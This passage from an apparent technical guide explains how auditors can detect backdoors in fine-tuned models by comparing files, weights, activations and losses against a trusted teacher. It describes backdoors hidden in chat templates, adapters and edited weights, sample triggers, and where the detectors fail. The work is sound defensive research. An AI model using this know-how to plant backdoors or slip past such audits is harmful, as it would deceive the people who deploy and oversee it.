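This check covers only the layers the trainer froze. If the trainer trained only ResNet-18's new output layer, the frozen layers contain 11,176,512 of the student's 11,181,642 parameters, or 99.95%. If the trainer also retrained the network's last and largest stage, which has 8,393,728 parameters, the frozen share falls to about 25%. If the trainer fine-tuned the whole network, the check covers nothing.

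Batch normalisation layers can cause a false alarm. They rescale activations using running averages of the activations' mean and variance. PyTorch updates these averages during training, even if the layer's weights are frozen, unless the trainer also switches the layer to evaluation mode. ResNet-18 has 9,600 of these averages, which are not included in its parameter count. If they are the only numbers that differ in the frozen layers, ordinary training is the likely cause. They still affect the outputs, so an auditor who has the training data could recompute them to check.

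### Settings, tokenizer and template

A student's behaviour also depends on the files stored with its weights. The ResNet-18 configuration file sets the image size and the numbers used to scale each colour. A trainer using X-rays might have good reason to change these. The list of category names also needs checking, because swapping two names would make the student give wrong answers without changing its weights.

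*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* points out that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without altering its base weights. A student may therefore have been tampered with even if its base is identical to the teacher. The auditor should check that the adapter applies only to the layers the trainer listed and that its matrices have the declared rank. Some adapter files also contain complete replacement layers, which the trainer should have listed too.

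A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, which selects a row in the model's first table of weights. The teacher's tokens should keep their numbers in the student, and the rules for splitting text should stay the same unless the trainer has explained the change. According to the survey, an altered tokenizer can change how a model receives dangerous strings.

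Added vocabulary is normal when a student has to handle new terms or markers. In a model with rows of 4,096 numbers, eight new tokens add 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights to the input embedding table, and as many again to the output layer if it has its own table. The table may also contain unused rows, because some tools round its size up to a multiple of 64 for speed. With that rounding, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens plus eight new ones gives a table of 32,064 rows.

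New tokens can also be used for sabotage. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026), which studies moving a tokenizer from one language model to another, describes malicious tokens that a model becomes unusually likely to produce. Comparing files can only list the new tokens, so to find a malicious one, the paper recommends measuring how often the model produces each token before and after the change. A harmless change tends to shift the frequencies of related tokens slightly, while sabotage often makes one token or a small group much more frequent.

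A language model's chat template is short enough to compare line by line. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put backdoors in the templates of 18 models without changing their weights. On average, the trigger cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, while accuracy without the trigger did not measurably change. The backdoor took up fewer than ten lines in templates that can be hundreds of lines long. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the poisoned files the researchers uploaded.

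Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it with the one in the original developer's repository. They warn that organisations often edit templates for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions, so flagging every difference would produce too many false alarms at scale. This is less of a problem for an auditor with one student model, who can ask the trainer about each edit. The most suspicious edits are lines that check the user's message for a particular phrase and then insert instructions. An attacker can disguise the phrase by encoding it, but the added lines will still appear in the comparison.

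| Part of the student | Expected changes | Changes that need an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | A resized output layer; adapter operations beside the matrices they adapt | Extra branches; unusual operations; a connection from the input to a late layer |
| Tensors | New output-layer shapes; adapter matrices; rows for new tokens | Unlisted tensors; data after the last tensor |
| Frozen layers | None in the weights | Any changed weight |
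| Settings and code | New category names; input scaling that suits the new data | New code; settings that load code from elsewhere |
| Tokenizer | Tokens that the trainer listed | New numbers for old tokens; different splitting rules |
| Chat template | Documented instructions | Conditions that look for particular phrases |

The auditor can find data after the last tensor by comparing the file's length with the position where that tensor ends, which many formats give in the header. This comparison would have exposed the Windows programs hidden in the models that Düzgün described.

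### Innocent causes of a mismatch

An untampered student can differ in structure from its teacher because someone has prepared it for deployment. Converting a model to another format may rename its tensors, reorder their dimensions or split one operation into several. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, shrinks the file and adds operations that convert between number formats. PyTorch lists the same number of parameters for its quantized ResNet-18 as for the original, but the file is 11.2 MB instead of 44.7 MB.

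An operation added without malicious intent can still be unsafe. Childress and colleagues cite a scan of 1,680 ONNX graphs that found 269 in which information could leak between inputs processed together. Misuse of a standard quantization operation let one user's input affect another's result.

Layer fusion combines neighbouring operations to make a model faster. In ResNet-18, a convolution with weights W comes before each batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by γ and adds β. For an input x, the two steps together give

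$$\gamma\,\frac{Wx-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta \;=\; \left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}W\right)x+\left(\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right-hand side is a single convolution with new weights and a bias. Fusing all 20 pairs reduces the graph from 69 operations to 49. It also replaces the 9,600 values of γ and β with 4,800 biases, so the 10-category student has 11,176,842 parameters instead of 11,181,642. Fusing changes nearly every weight, even in the frozen layers, but the outputs stay the same apart from rounding.

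When a trainer merges an adapter, they add the product of its matrices to the teacher's weights and no longer store the matrices separately. The student then has the same tensors and shapes as the teacher. The frozen-layer check fails for every matrix the adapter changed, even though the trainer may truthfully say that the teacher's weights stayed frozen during training.

The best solution is to get the student as it was before conversion, with any adapter in a separate file. The auditor can then compare it with the teacher, repeat the conversion and check that the result matches the deployed file. If only the converted student is available, the auditor can convert the trusted teacher with the same tool and settings. Frozen layers should then usually match. But some quantization methods use sample data to decide how to round the weights, so the auditor needs the same samples to get an exact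 match.

### Backdoors in ordinary weights

Comparing structure cannot find a backdoor in the values of the ordinary weights. A student trained on poisoned data, as in BadNets, can have the same graph, tensor names, shapes and settings as one trained on clean data.

Direct edits to the weights can also leave the structure unchanged. Childress and colleagues describe an attack that hides a tiny network inside an image classifier by overwriting a few of its filters. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which plants a backdoor in a language model by editing a few of its weight matrices, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Its success rate was often close to 100%.

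The bit-for-bit check would expose either edit in a layer the trainer had declared frozen, but not in a fine-tuned layer, where legitimate training also changes the weights.

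## Comparing weights

In fine-tuned layers, an auditor has to tell a backdoor apart from the much larger changes that honest training makes.

### Size alone is a poor signal

For each matrix in the network, the weight difference is ΔW = W_S − W_T, the student's weights minus the teacher's. The usual measure of its size is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

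$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

If fine-tuning moves three weights by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.02 and leaves the rest alone, the norm is √0.0009 = 0.03.

The average size of a model's weights did not distinguish backdoored image classifiers from clean ones in the TrojAI programme, although a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) averaged the norms of each model's weight tensors. The clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that this average separated them with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

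The norm of ΔW does only slightly better than that test, which used the weights themselves. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) measured the norm in adapters for three language models and found an average AUC between 0.57 and 0.61. AUC is the probability that a test scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

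The norm is so insensitive because a small perpendicular change barely increases it. If honest training changes a matrix by an amount with norm 2.00, and a backdoor adds a perpendicular change with norm 0.20, the total change has norm √(2.00² + 0.20²) ≈ 2.01, an increase of half a percent. Using a different learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can easily change the norm by more than that.

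### Singular values

The norm also ignores how the change is arranged. Consider two possible weight differences for a tiny layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$\mathrm{diag}(3, 0) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{diag}(2.12, 2.12) = \begin{pmatrix} 2.12 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.12 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight changes diag(3, 0) and diag(2.12, 2.12) both have a Frobenius norm of 3.00, to two decimal places. However, diag(3, 0) changes the layer's output by 3 for the input (1, 0) and has no effect on the output for (0, 1), while diag(2.12, 2.12) changes the output by 2.12 for every input of length 1. A backdoor should look more like diag(3, 0), because it has to change the output for one kind of input without affecting the output for others.

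Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds this kind of structure in a matrix of any size. It splits ΔW into a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece has an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength σᵢ, called a singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For an input a, the piece adds σᵢ(vᵢ·a) to the output along uᵢ, where vᵢ·a is the amount of a that lies along vᵢ. The largest singular value is the largest change ΔW can make to the output for an input of length 1.

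The singular values of diag(3, 0) are 3 and 0, and those of diag(2.12, 2.12) are both 2.12. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is about 3 for both matrices.

In these two examples the directions line up with individual inputs, which is rare in practice and makes the answer easy to see without SVD. A matrix whose four entries are all 1.5 also has singular values of 3 and 0. It turns the input (0.71, 0.71) into (2.12, 2.12), which has length 3, and turns (0.71, −0.71) into zero. An auditor looking for unusually large single weights would see nothing odd in this matrix.

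There is a theoretical reason to expect backdoors to be concentrated. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, consider what happens when training fits a matrix W to a single input v. At each step, the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) has the form gₜvᵀ, where gₜ depends on the current error. After T steps with learning rate η,

$$\Delta W = -\eta \left( \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \right) v^{\top}$$

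This has only one nonzero singular value, and its input direction is v. A trigger that recurs in every poisoned example could have a similar but less clean effect, because real training mixes thousands of examples and the activations that represent the trigger vary with the surrounding text. Honest training can also produce a concentrated change, for example if it teaches a model to open every answer in the same way.

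### Classifying models by their weights

If no single measurement of ΔW is reliable, a classifier could learn from examples how to combine several. Huster and colleagues' 2024 method was an early success with this approach. They tested whether a simple weighted sum of a model's weights could separate clean models from backdoored ones, after training it on known examples of both.

1. Subtract the reference, usually the common teacher, from every model, and divide each tensor by its standard deviation so that all tensors have a similar scale.
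2. Train a small classifier on each tensor separately and keep the 25 tensors that work best on models held out of the training. Otherwise a word table with 20 million entries could crowd out an informative tensor with only 64.
3. Within those tensors, calculate how well each weight separates the two groups by itself, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these 1,000 numbers. It multiplies each by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

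Subtracting the same numbers from every model cannot by itself change whether a weighted sum can separate them. In practice, it made the classifier more reliable on fine-tuned models, as TrojAI's public tests show:

| TrojAI round and task | AUC with the reference subtracted | AUC without |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 |
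| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The reinforcement learning models started from random weights and had no common teacher, which explains why subtraction made no difference to them. The result in round 13 is more worrying, because the classifier did no better than chance on test models whose triggers differed from those in the training models. Trigger inversion, a rival method that searches for inputs that cause misbehaviour, reached 0.93.

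The classifier also needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture. Many of the classifiers performed poorly in an earlier TrojAI round, which provided only about 23 models for each combination of task and architecture. An auditor with only the suspect model and its teacher would have to train all those models and guess what kind of backdoor to put in some of them.

When Huster and colleagues gave a classifier the plain norm of every tensor separately, its accuracy rose from 50% to 64%. The backdoor apparently changed the pattern of norms across the network but not their average.

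#### Permuted hidden units

All these comparisons assume that a given position in a matrix means the same thing in every model. This is usually true of students with a common teacher, because they keep its order of units, but not of models trained from separate random starts. Suppose two such models compute the same function, but one has units with weights 0.5 and −0.3, and the other has the same units in the opposite order. Subtracting the first model's weights from the second's gives −0.8 and 0.8 instead of zeros.

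Huster and colleagues saw the effect of unit order on image classifiers trained from random weights. Their detection AUC was 0.54 on a network for handwritten digits and 0.44 on one for traffic signs. Sorting the values within each tensor from smallest to largest, which gives the same list whatever the order of the units, raised the AUCs to 0.87 and 0.90.

However, sorting discards each weight's position, which is useful for fine-tuned models. In round 11, sorting cut the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. An auditor with the right teacher should therefore compare the weights without sorting them.

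An attacker could also shuffle a student's units after training so that subtracting the teacher's weights no longer gives a useful result. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that this would make the student's distance from the teacher suspiciously large. The auditor could then match the student's units to the teacher's, as in Zhu and colleagues' test, and restore the original order.

#### The new output layer

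An auditor can't subtract the teacher's weights from those in an image classifier's new output layer, so Huster and colleagues leave that layer out. Each of its rows holds the weights for one category, so an auditor can compare the rows with one another instead. Reese and colleagues describe how a TrojAI team adds up the weights in each row and looks for an unusually large total.

The method is meant to detect triggers that push any input into one target category. The model has to assign a much wider range of inputs to that category than to the others, so the category's row tends to accumulate positive weights. If nine of ten rows have totals between −1 and 1 and the tenth has a total of 6, the tenth category is worth investigating. This works only when the activations entering the layer are never negative, as in many common image classifiers. A category that is much more common in the training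 data might also have an unusually high total.

### Monitoring inputs along the changed directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference, ΔW, to judge individual inputs instead of whole models. Their method needs no labelled examples of backdoors, but the student must be running because the method measures activations along directions derived from ΔW.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts end in a matrix that adds its output to the model's running activations.

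1. Subtract the teacher's version of these two matrices from the student's in every layer.
2. Apply SVD to each difference and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run the student on ordinary conversations. At every token, calculate the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Record the lowest and highest value for each direction.
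4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

The number of false alarms has a simple upper limit. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary inputs and another one arrives. If all n come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new one sets a record high with probability 1/n. The same is true of a record low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most

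$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 4%. The calculation counts an input once for every range it leaves, so the true rate can be much lower. Zhong and Raghunathan measured false alarm rates below 1%.

In tests on language models that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger, the method flagged 97% to 100% of triggered prompts for four of five adapters, and 93% to 100% for three groups of fully fine-tuned models. For five models backdoored through poisoned human ratings, it flagged an average of 99.7%.

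The fifth adapter, which had several alternative triggers, was much harder to detect. The monitor flagged only 27% of its triggered prompts, and 67% once the model had written its answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and so widened the normal ranges. When they trained a replacement with rarer triggers, the rates were 53% and 70%. Common words therefore seem to explain only part of the problem, but the comparison is less certain because the replacement was also somewhat incoherent.

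The monitor also gave mixed results on broader behaviours, tested with three models whose developers had trained them to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter or dangerous biology. After the models had answered, it flagged between 36% and 95% of inputs on the forgotten subject.

Subtracting the teacher's weights from the student's before applying SVD was important for detection. Without the subtraction, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, presumably because the largest directions in the student's own weights reflect what the teacher had already learned.

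The monitor's main limitation in an audit before release is that it has nothing to flag if none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger. The directions can still help an auditor learn what fine-tuning taught a model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and read the ones with the most extreme values along each direction. For the Qwen model, 26 directions seemed to involve emoji, compared with one or two for the others. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. The emoji use was ordinary adaptation, so a prominent direction is not evidence of tampering until someone has worked out what it does.

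### Detectors for adapters

A LoRA adapter contains ΔW, so an auditor can analyse it without running the model or downloading the teacher. Repositories hold so many adapters that a fast check of the weights would be useful.

#### Measuring concentration

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a detector on the idea that backdoors concentrate ΔW in a few directions. It calculates five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer:

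- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value divided by the sum of them all
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

Dividing each singular value by the sum of the singular values gives its share, πᵢ. The largest share is 1.0 for diag(3, 0) and 0.5 for diag(2.12, 2.12). The entropy of the shares, −Σπᵢ log πᵢ, is 0 for the first matrix and 0.69 for the second. Both statistics differ between the matrices, even though the Frobenius norms are the same.

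A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values per matrix, so the researchers can compute them all from a 16 by 16 matrix instead of decomposing one with thousands of rows. They feed the resulting 20 numbers into a logistic regression. For each of three models with two to three billion parameters, they trained this classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 more of each. It classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each model.

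Individually, the statistics that measure concentration detected tampering better than those that measure size. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.57 to 0.61 for the norm, 0.62 to 0.65 for the largest singular value, 0.75 to 0.83 for the largest singular value's share, and 0.79 to 0.98 for kurtosis. The best single statistic was different for each model.

The directions sometimes contained a clue to the hidden behaviour. In one model, the researchers compared the strongest output direction with the vocabulary tokens. At a 5% poisoning rate, a token from the "HACK" family, part of the attacker's chosen output, ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually outside the top 20, as with clean adapters.

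Despite the perfect scores, which included no false alarms on 50 clean test adapters, the detector's actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 6%. More importantly, the poisoned adapters used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", in training and testing, so the results don't show that the detector would recognise a different kind of backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each model family and assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade it.

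#### Transfer across model sizes

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a simpler statistic that worked perfectly on one model but failed on a larger one. The LoRA adapters in this study turned a language model into a detector of prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions. The backdoor made them label an attack as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

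Lelle calculated the norm of ΔW for all 196 matrices in each adapter, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation across the matrices. For a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones, but the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. Poisoning increased the norms of the feed-forward matrices by 2–3% on average and those of the attention matrices by 0.4–1.4%, which made the norms more uneven.

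When Lelle repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, the AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.65, mainly because of the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters with the smaller teacher, but only about a quarter of a standard deviation with the larger one. As a result, a clean adapter with one seed often scored higher than a poisoned adapter with another.

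With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor's average attack success rate was 96% on the larger teacher and 31% on the smaller one. The larger model evidently needed fewer poisoned examples, and the size of its weight changes gave less sign of the poisoning.

Thresholds did not carry over between adapter ranks either. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is fairly easy to fix by using a separate threshold for each rank, because the adapter's settings file gives the rank and the statistic still separated poisoned adapters from clean ones within each rank.

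On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the same statistic had an AUC of only 0.56, but the average norm separated the adapters perfectly. That test included only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate two groups of three perfectly about one time in ten, and Lelle had 19 candidate statistics to choose from, so this result is weak evidence for the average norm.

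Lelle's results also conflict with the idea that backdoors are concentrated. In the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, most measures of concentration performed close to chance, and the norms did best. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the opposite. They examined the attention matrices of one late layer, while Lelle combined measurements from the whole adapter, which could have averaged away a change concentrated in one place. The tasks and triggers also differed. Until somebody tests both sets of statistics on the same adapters, an auditor has no good reason to rely on only one set.

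Lelle suggests that comparing each suspect with several clean adapters trained for the same teacher with different seeds might recover the lost signal. The next method uses a similar baseline, but for each token separately.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. It needs the teacher, five clean students for a baseline, and one more clean student as a reference, but no poisoned examples. The auditor never runs the suspect model.

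The idea is that a model which has learned to watch for a token must have changed the matrices that read that token. Khilar subtracts the weights of the reference student, W_C, from the suspect's:

$$D = (W_S - W_T) - (W_C - W_T) = W_S - W_C$$

The next step is to calculate how strongly D acts on each token k in layer l. Khilar calls this the token's salience:

$$s_l(k) = \text{average over the layer's input matrices of } \lVert D\, x_l(k) \rVert$$

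Here x_l(k) is the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches layer l. If D were diag(3, 0), a token represented by (1, 0) would have a salience of 3 and one represented by (0, 1) would have a salience of 0. If D were diag(2.12, 2.12), both would have a salience of 2.12, so they would tie in the ranking.

A token's representation changes as it passes through the network, so its entry in the input embedding table is suitable only for the first layer. For later layers, Khilar runs the trusted teacher on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the resulting representations. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every student of that teacher. When tested on twelve backdoored models, this approach found the right word in all twelve, while using the embedding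 table at every layer found it in eight.

#### Correcting for what every student shares

Ranking tokens by salience alone works badly because a token at the top of the list may be there in every student. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task, because those directions depend on the teacher. This is why the raw rankings of two unrelated, clean students had a correlation of 0.78.

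Khilar therefore calculates how unusual each token's salience is for that token. The clean students provide the baseline. Five students make ten pairs, and each pair gives a value for the salience of every token when neither model has a backdoor. The mean μ(k) and standard deviation sd(k) of these values turn the suspect's salience into a standard score:

$$z(k) = \frac{s(k) - \mu(k)}{\mathrm{sd}(k)}$$

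Suppose "capital" has a salience of 9.0 in the suspect and "ledger" has 5.0, so the raw ranking puts "capital" first. But if "capital" averages 8.8 across the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.4, its standard score is only 0.5. If "ledger" averages 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3, its standard score is 8.0, and it moves to the top.

In a test on three backdoored models, the method found the trigger in all three with this correction and in none without it.

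The method repeats the calculation in several early layers, separately for the attention and feed-forward matrices, and keeps each token's highest score. It then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the token with the highest remaining score.

#### Results

Khilar taught small language models to answer questions about capital cities and to ignore any wrong answer the user suggested. The backdoored models instead agreed with the user when the trigger came before the question. Other prefixes, used as decoys, shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers. The decoys for the trigger "Quartz ledger:" included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". A method that merely detected unusual prefixes would often pick a word that appeared only in a decoy.

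Khilar wrote down the final method before testing it on new triggers. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The 14 models contained only six different triggers, because Khilar trained several models with each.

The auditor can also judge whether a student is suspicious at all by comparing its highest standard score with those of clean students not used in the baseline. At first, this check flagged two of six clean models. Khilar had trained those two at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weights had stayed closer to the teacher's.

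That matters because the check subtracts an ordinary clean student from the suspect. Suppose clean students usually move a distance of 2.00 from the teacher in some layer, but the suspect has moved only 0.50. The subtraction then leaves mostly the clean student's own movement, which does not resemble the pairs in the baseline. Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's difference from the teacher to the typical size for clean students before subtracting. Here that means multiplying the suspect's difference by 4. With rescaling, the check flagged none of the six clean models in the test and still flagged every backdoored one.

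#### Limits

All the models in the main tests had half a billion parameters or fewer, and the question-answering task was synthetic. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, far more than many attacks need. The statistic also fails to detect tampering designed to evade it.

Khilar also kept the embedding table frozen, which made tampering harder to detect. If a trainer updates that table, an auditor can measure directly how far each token's row has moved. Khilar cites an earlier method, E-PUR, that measured this for the language model BERT and divided the distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency. A trigger word scored 0.44, while ordinary words scored below 0.1.

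A high rank shows that fine-tuning treated a token unusually, but it doesn't show that a backdoor works. When Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to the teacher's value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the behaviour did not depend on those weights. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still ranked the trigger first. To find out what a candidate word does, the auditor has to run the model with it, preferably on an isolated machine.

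### Why larger models are harder

TrojAI tested weight analysis on a wider range of models than any of these studies. Reese and colleagues conclude that the method performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available and "degrades significantly on ...".

One TrojAI team trained classifiers on simple statistics of each model's weights, such as means, norms and singular values. The AUC was 0.99 for two sets of malware detectors and one set of reinforcement learning models, 0.95 for language models, and 0.75 for object detectors. It was only 0.72 for a third set of malware detectors, so model size alone does not explain the differences.

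Reese and colleagues also varied the model's size while keeping the dataset and type of trigger fixed, and found that detection was less accurate for larger models. They offer two explanations. In a large model, a strong backdoor can consist of many tiny weight changes, while a small model needs bigger changes to individual weights. Large models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which statistics matter. They advise caution about the trend because the architectures also differed in ways other than size.

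Spare capacity matters as well as size. If a task uses most of a network's capacity, a backdoor has to share weights with it and is more likely to leave a visible trace. A network much larger than its task requires has many weights that the task barely uses, and a backdoor can use those instead. Transfer learning often creates this situation, for instance when a company adapts a large general-purpose model to sort emails into a few categories.

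Once the classifier is trained, weight analysis is usually fast. The team's programs took between 9 and 50 minutes to check all the models in most rounds, although the object detectors took about 34 hours. Trigger inversion is much slower, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew. It can also produce the trigger, whereas most weight analysis gives only a probability that a backdoor exists. Reese and colleagues suggest combining the two in future work, using weight analysis to screen models quickly and trigger inversion to check the ones it flags. On large models, though, a student that passes the weight screen may still have a backdoor.

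## Comparing loss values and outputs

An auditor can run the student and a reference on the same inputs and compare the results instead of searching the weights for a backdoor. This is practical for large models, and some of the methods work without access to the weights. But a backdoor changes the outputs most on triggered inputs, which the auditor usually doesn't have.

### When two losses are comparable

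For a classifier or a language model, the usual loss on an input x with correct answer y is

$$L(x, y) = -\ln p(y \mid x)$$

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y. If the teacher gives "stop" a probability of 98% for a photograph of a stop sign, its loss is 0.02. If the student gives it 71%, its loss is 0.34. The loss is zero for complete confidence in the right answer and has no upper limit.

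The losses of two models are comparable only if both models receive the same inputs, prepared the same way, and are scored against the same correct answers. Cropping an image differently or using another chat template can change the loss even if the weights are identical.

Losses are comparable only if the models also choose from the same set of outputs. A model that assigns equal probability to 1,000 categories has a loss of 6.9, while one that does this for 10 has a loss of 2.3, so a lower loss may only reflect fewer categories. An image classifier used as a teacher often has none of the student's categories, so its loss on the student's labels can't be computed. In that case, the auditor needs a clean reference student trained from the same teacher on trustworthy examples of the new task.

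For language models, the loss is normally an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose one model splits a sentence into 20 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another splits it into 25 tokens with an average loss of 1.7. The second model has the lower average, but its total loss is 42.5, compared with 40 for the first, so it predicted the sentence less well. This problem doesn't arise when the student keeps its teacher's tokenizer. When the tokenizers differ, the auditor can compare total losses for the same text.

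Even comparable losses can differ for harmless reasons. Doubling all of a classifier's logits makes it more confident without changing its answers. With two categories, the student's 71% would become 86% and its loss would fall from 0.34 to 0.15. Some ordinary training settings affect confidence in a similar way, so a small, uniform shift in the loss is weak evidence of tampering.

### What the average loss can reveal

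A backdoor can make a model fail badly on triggered inputs and barely change its average loss. Suppose 1 test input in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the student's loss on that input rises from 0.3 to 9.3. Its probability for the right answer has fallen from 74% to about 0.01%, but the average loss is now

$$\frac{9{,}999 \times 0.3 + 9.3}{10{,}000} = 0.3009$$

which is a rise of only 0.0009. Two honest students with different random seeds could easily differ by ten times as much. If the test set contains no triggers, the average need not rise at all.

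In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and found that the backdoors had a negligible effect on ordinary tasks, even though the poisoning was heavy (10% of the training examples for most of the models). Some models did score very differently on a test of truthfulness, which would give an auditor a reason to investigate but would not prove that there was a backdoor.

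Average loss is much better at revealing broad sabotage, such as wrong labels on a large share of the training examples. It can rise before accuracy falls, because it also reflects drops in the student's confidence in the correct label. For example, the student still labels the stop sign correctly, but its loss on that photograph is 17 times the teacher's.

Damage to a single category is easier to miss. If the loss for one of 100 equally common categories rises from 0.3 to 2.3, the overall average rises by only 0.02. The auditor should therefore calculate a separate average for each category, or for each type of text if the student is a language model.

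### Per-example loss gaps

An auditor can avoid the dilution by looking at each input separately. The loss gap between the student S and a reference R on one input is

$$g(x, y) = L_S(x, y) - L_R(x, y) = \ln \frac{p_R(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}$$

If the reference's loss on the triggered input above is 0.3, the gap is 9.0, no matter how many ordinary inputs the test set contains. The auditor sorts the inputs by gap and examines those with the largest gaps. To judge what is normal, the auditor can calculate the gaps between clean students on the same inputs. If these never exceed 4, a gap of 9 needs an explanation. The cause may be innocent, such as a mislabeled test input, since a model that is confident of the true answer has a very high loss when the label is wrong.

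This comparison still requires an input that activates the backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test on 16 samples with the real trigger inserted. The backdoored models gave the correct labels much lower scores than clean models did. The scores also differed when the researchers inserted varied candidate triggers that did not include the exact one. However, the scores were noisy and their dimensions varied by task, which made it hard to build one detector for all tasks.

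An auditor could take candidates from a weight-based method such as Khilar's and insert each one into a few ordinary inputs. Testing 100 candidates on 16 inputs takes only 1,600 runs of each model. Hughes and colleagues ran a much larger search without a reference model. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The search found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers knew which behaviour to look for and had put the trigger on the list themselves.

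### Divergence between output distributions

Loss takes account only of the probability of the correct answer. A divergence compares the probabilities of all possible answers, so the auditor doesn't need to know which one is correct. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For one input, with student probabilities p_S and teacher probabilities p_T, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v p_S(v)\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{m(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v p_T(v)\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{m(v)}, \qquad m(v) = \frac{p_S(v) + p_T(v)}{2}$$

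where v runs over every possible answer. The divergence is 0 if the two models give identical probabilities and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if they have no possible answers in common. If the teacher gives "stop" 98% and "speed limit" 2%, while the student gives them 71% and 29%, the divergence is 0.08.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, used this measure to look for poisoning that has no trigger phrase. The attacker links some content to a whole type of task, so that a student might, for example, mention Guatemala whenever a user asks for a short verse. The auditor knows neither the task nor the content. The search for the task has four steps:

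1. Collect prompts for many types of task. Sun and colleagues used 4,229 prompts covering 141 tasks.
2. Have the teacher continue each prompt for up to 64 tokens, always choosing its most likely next token.
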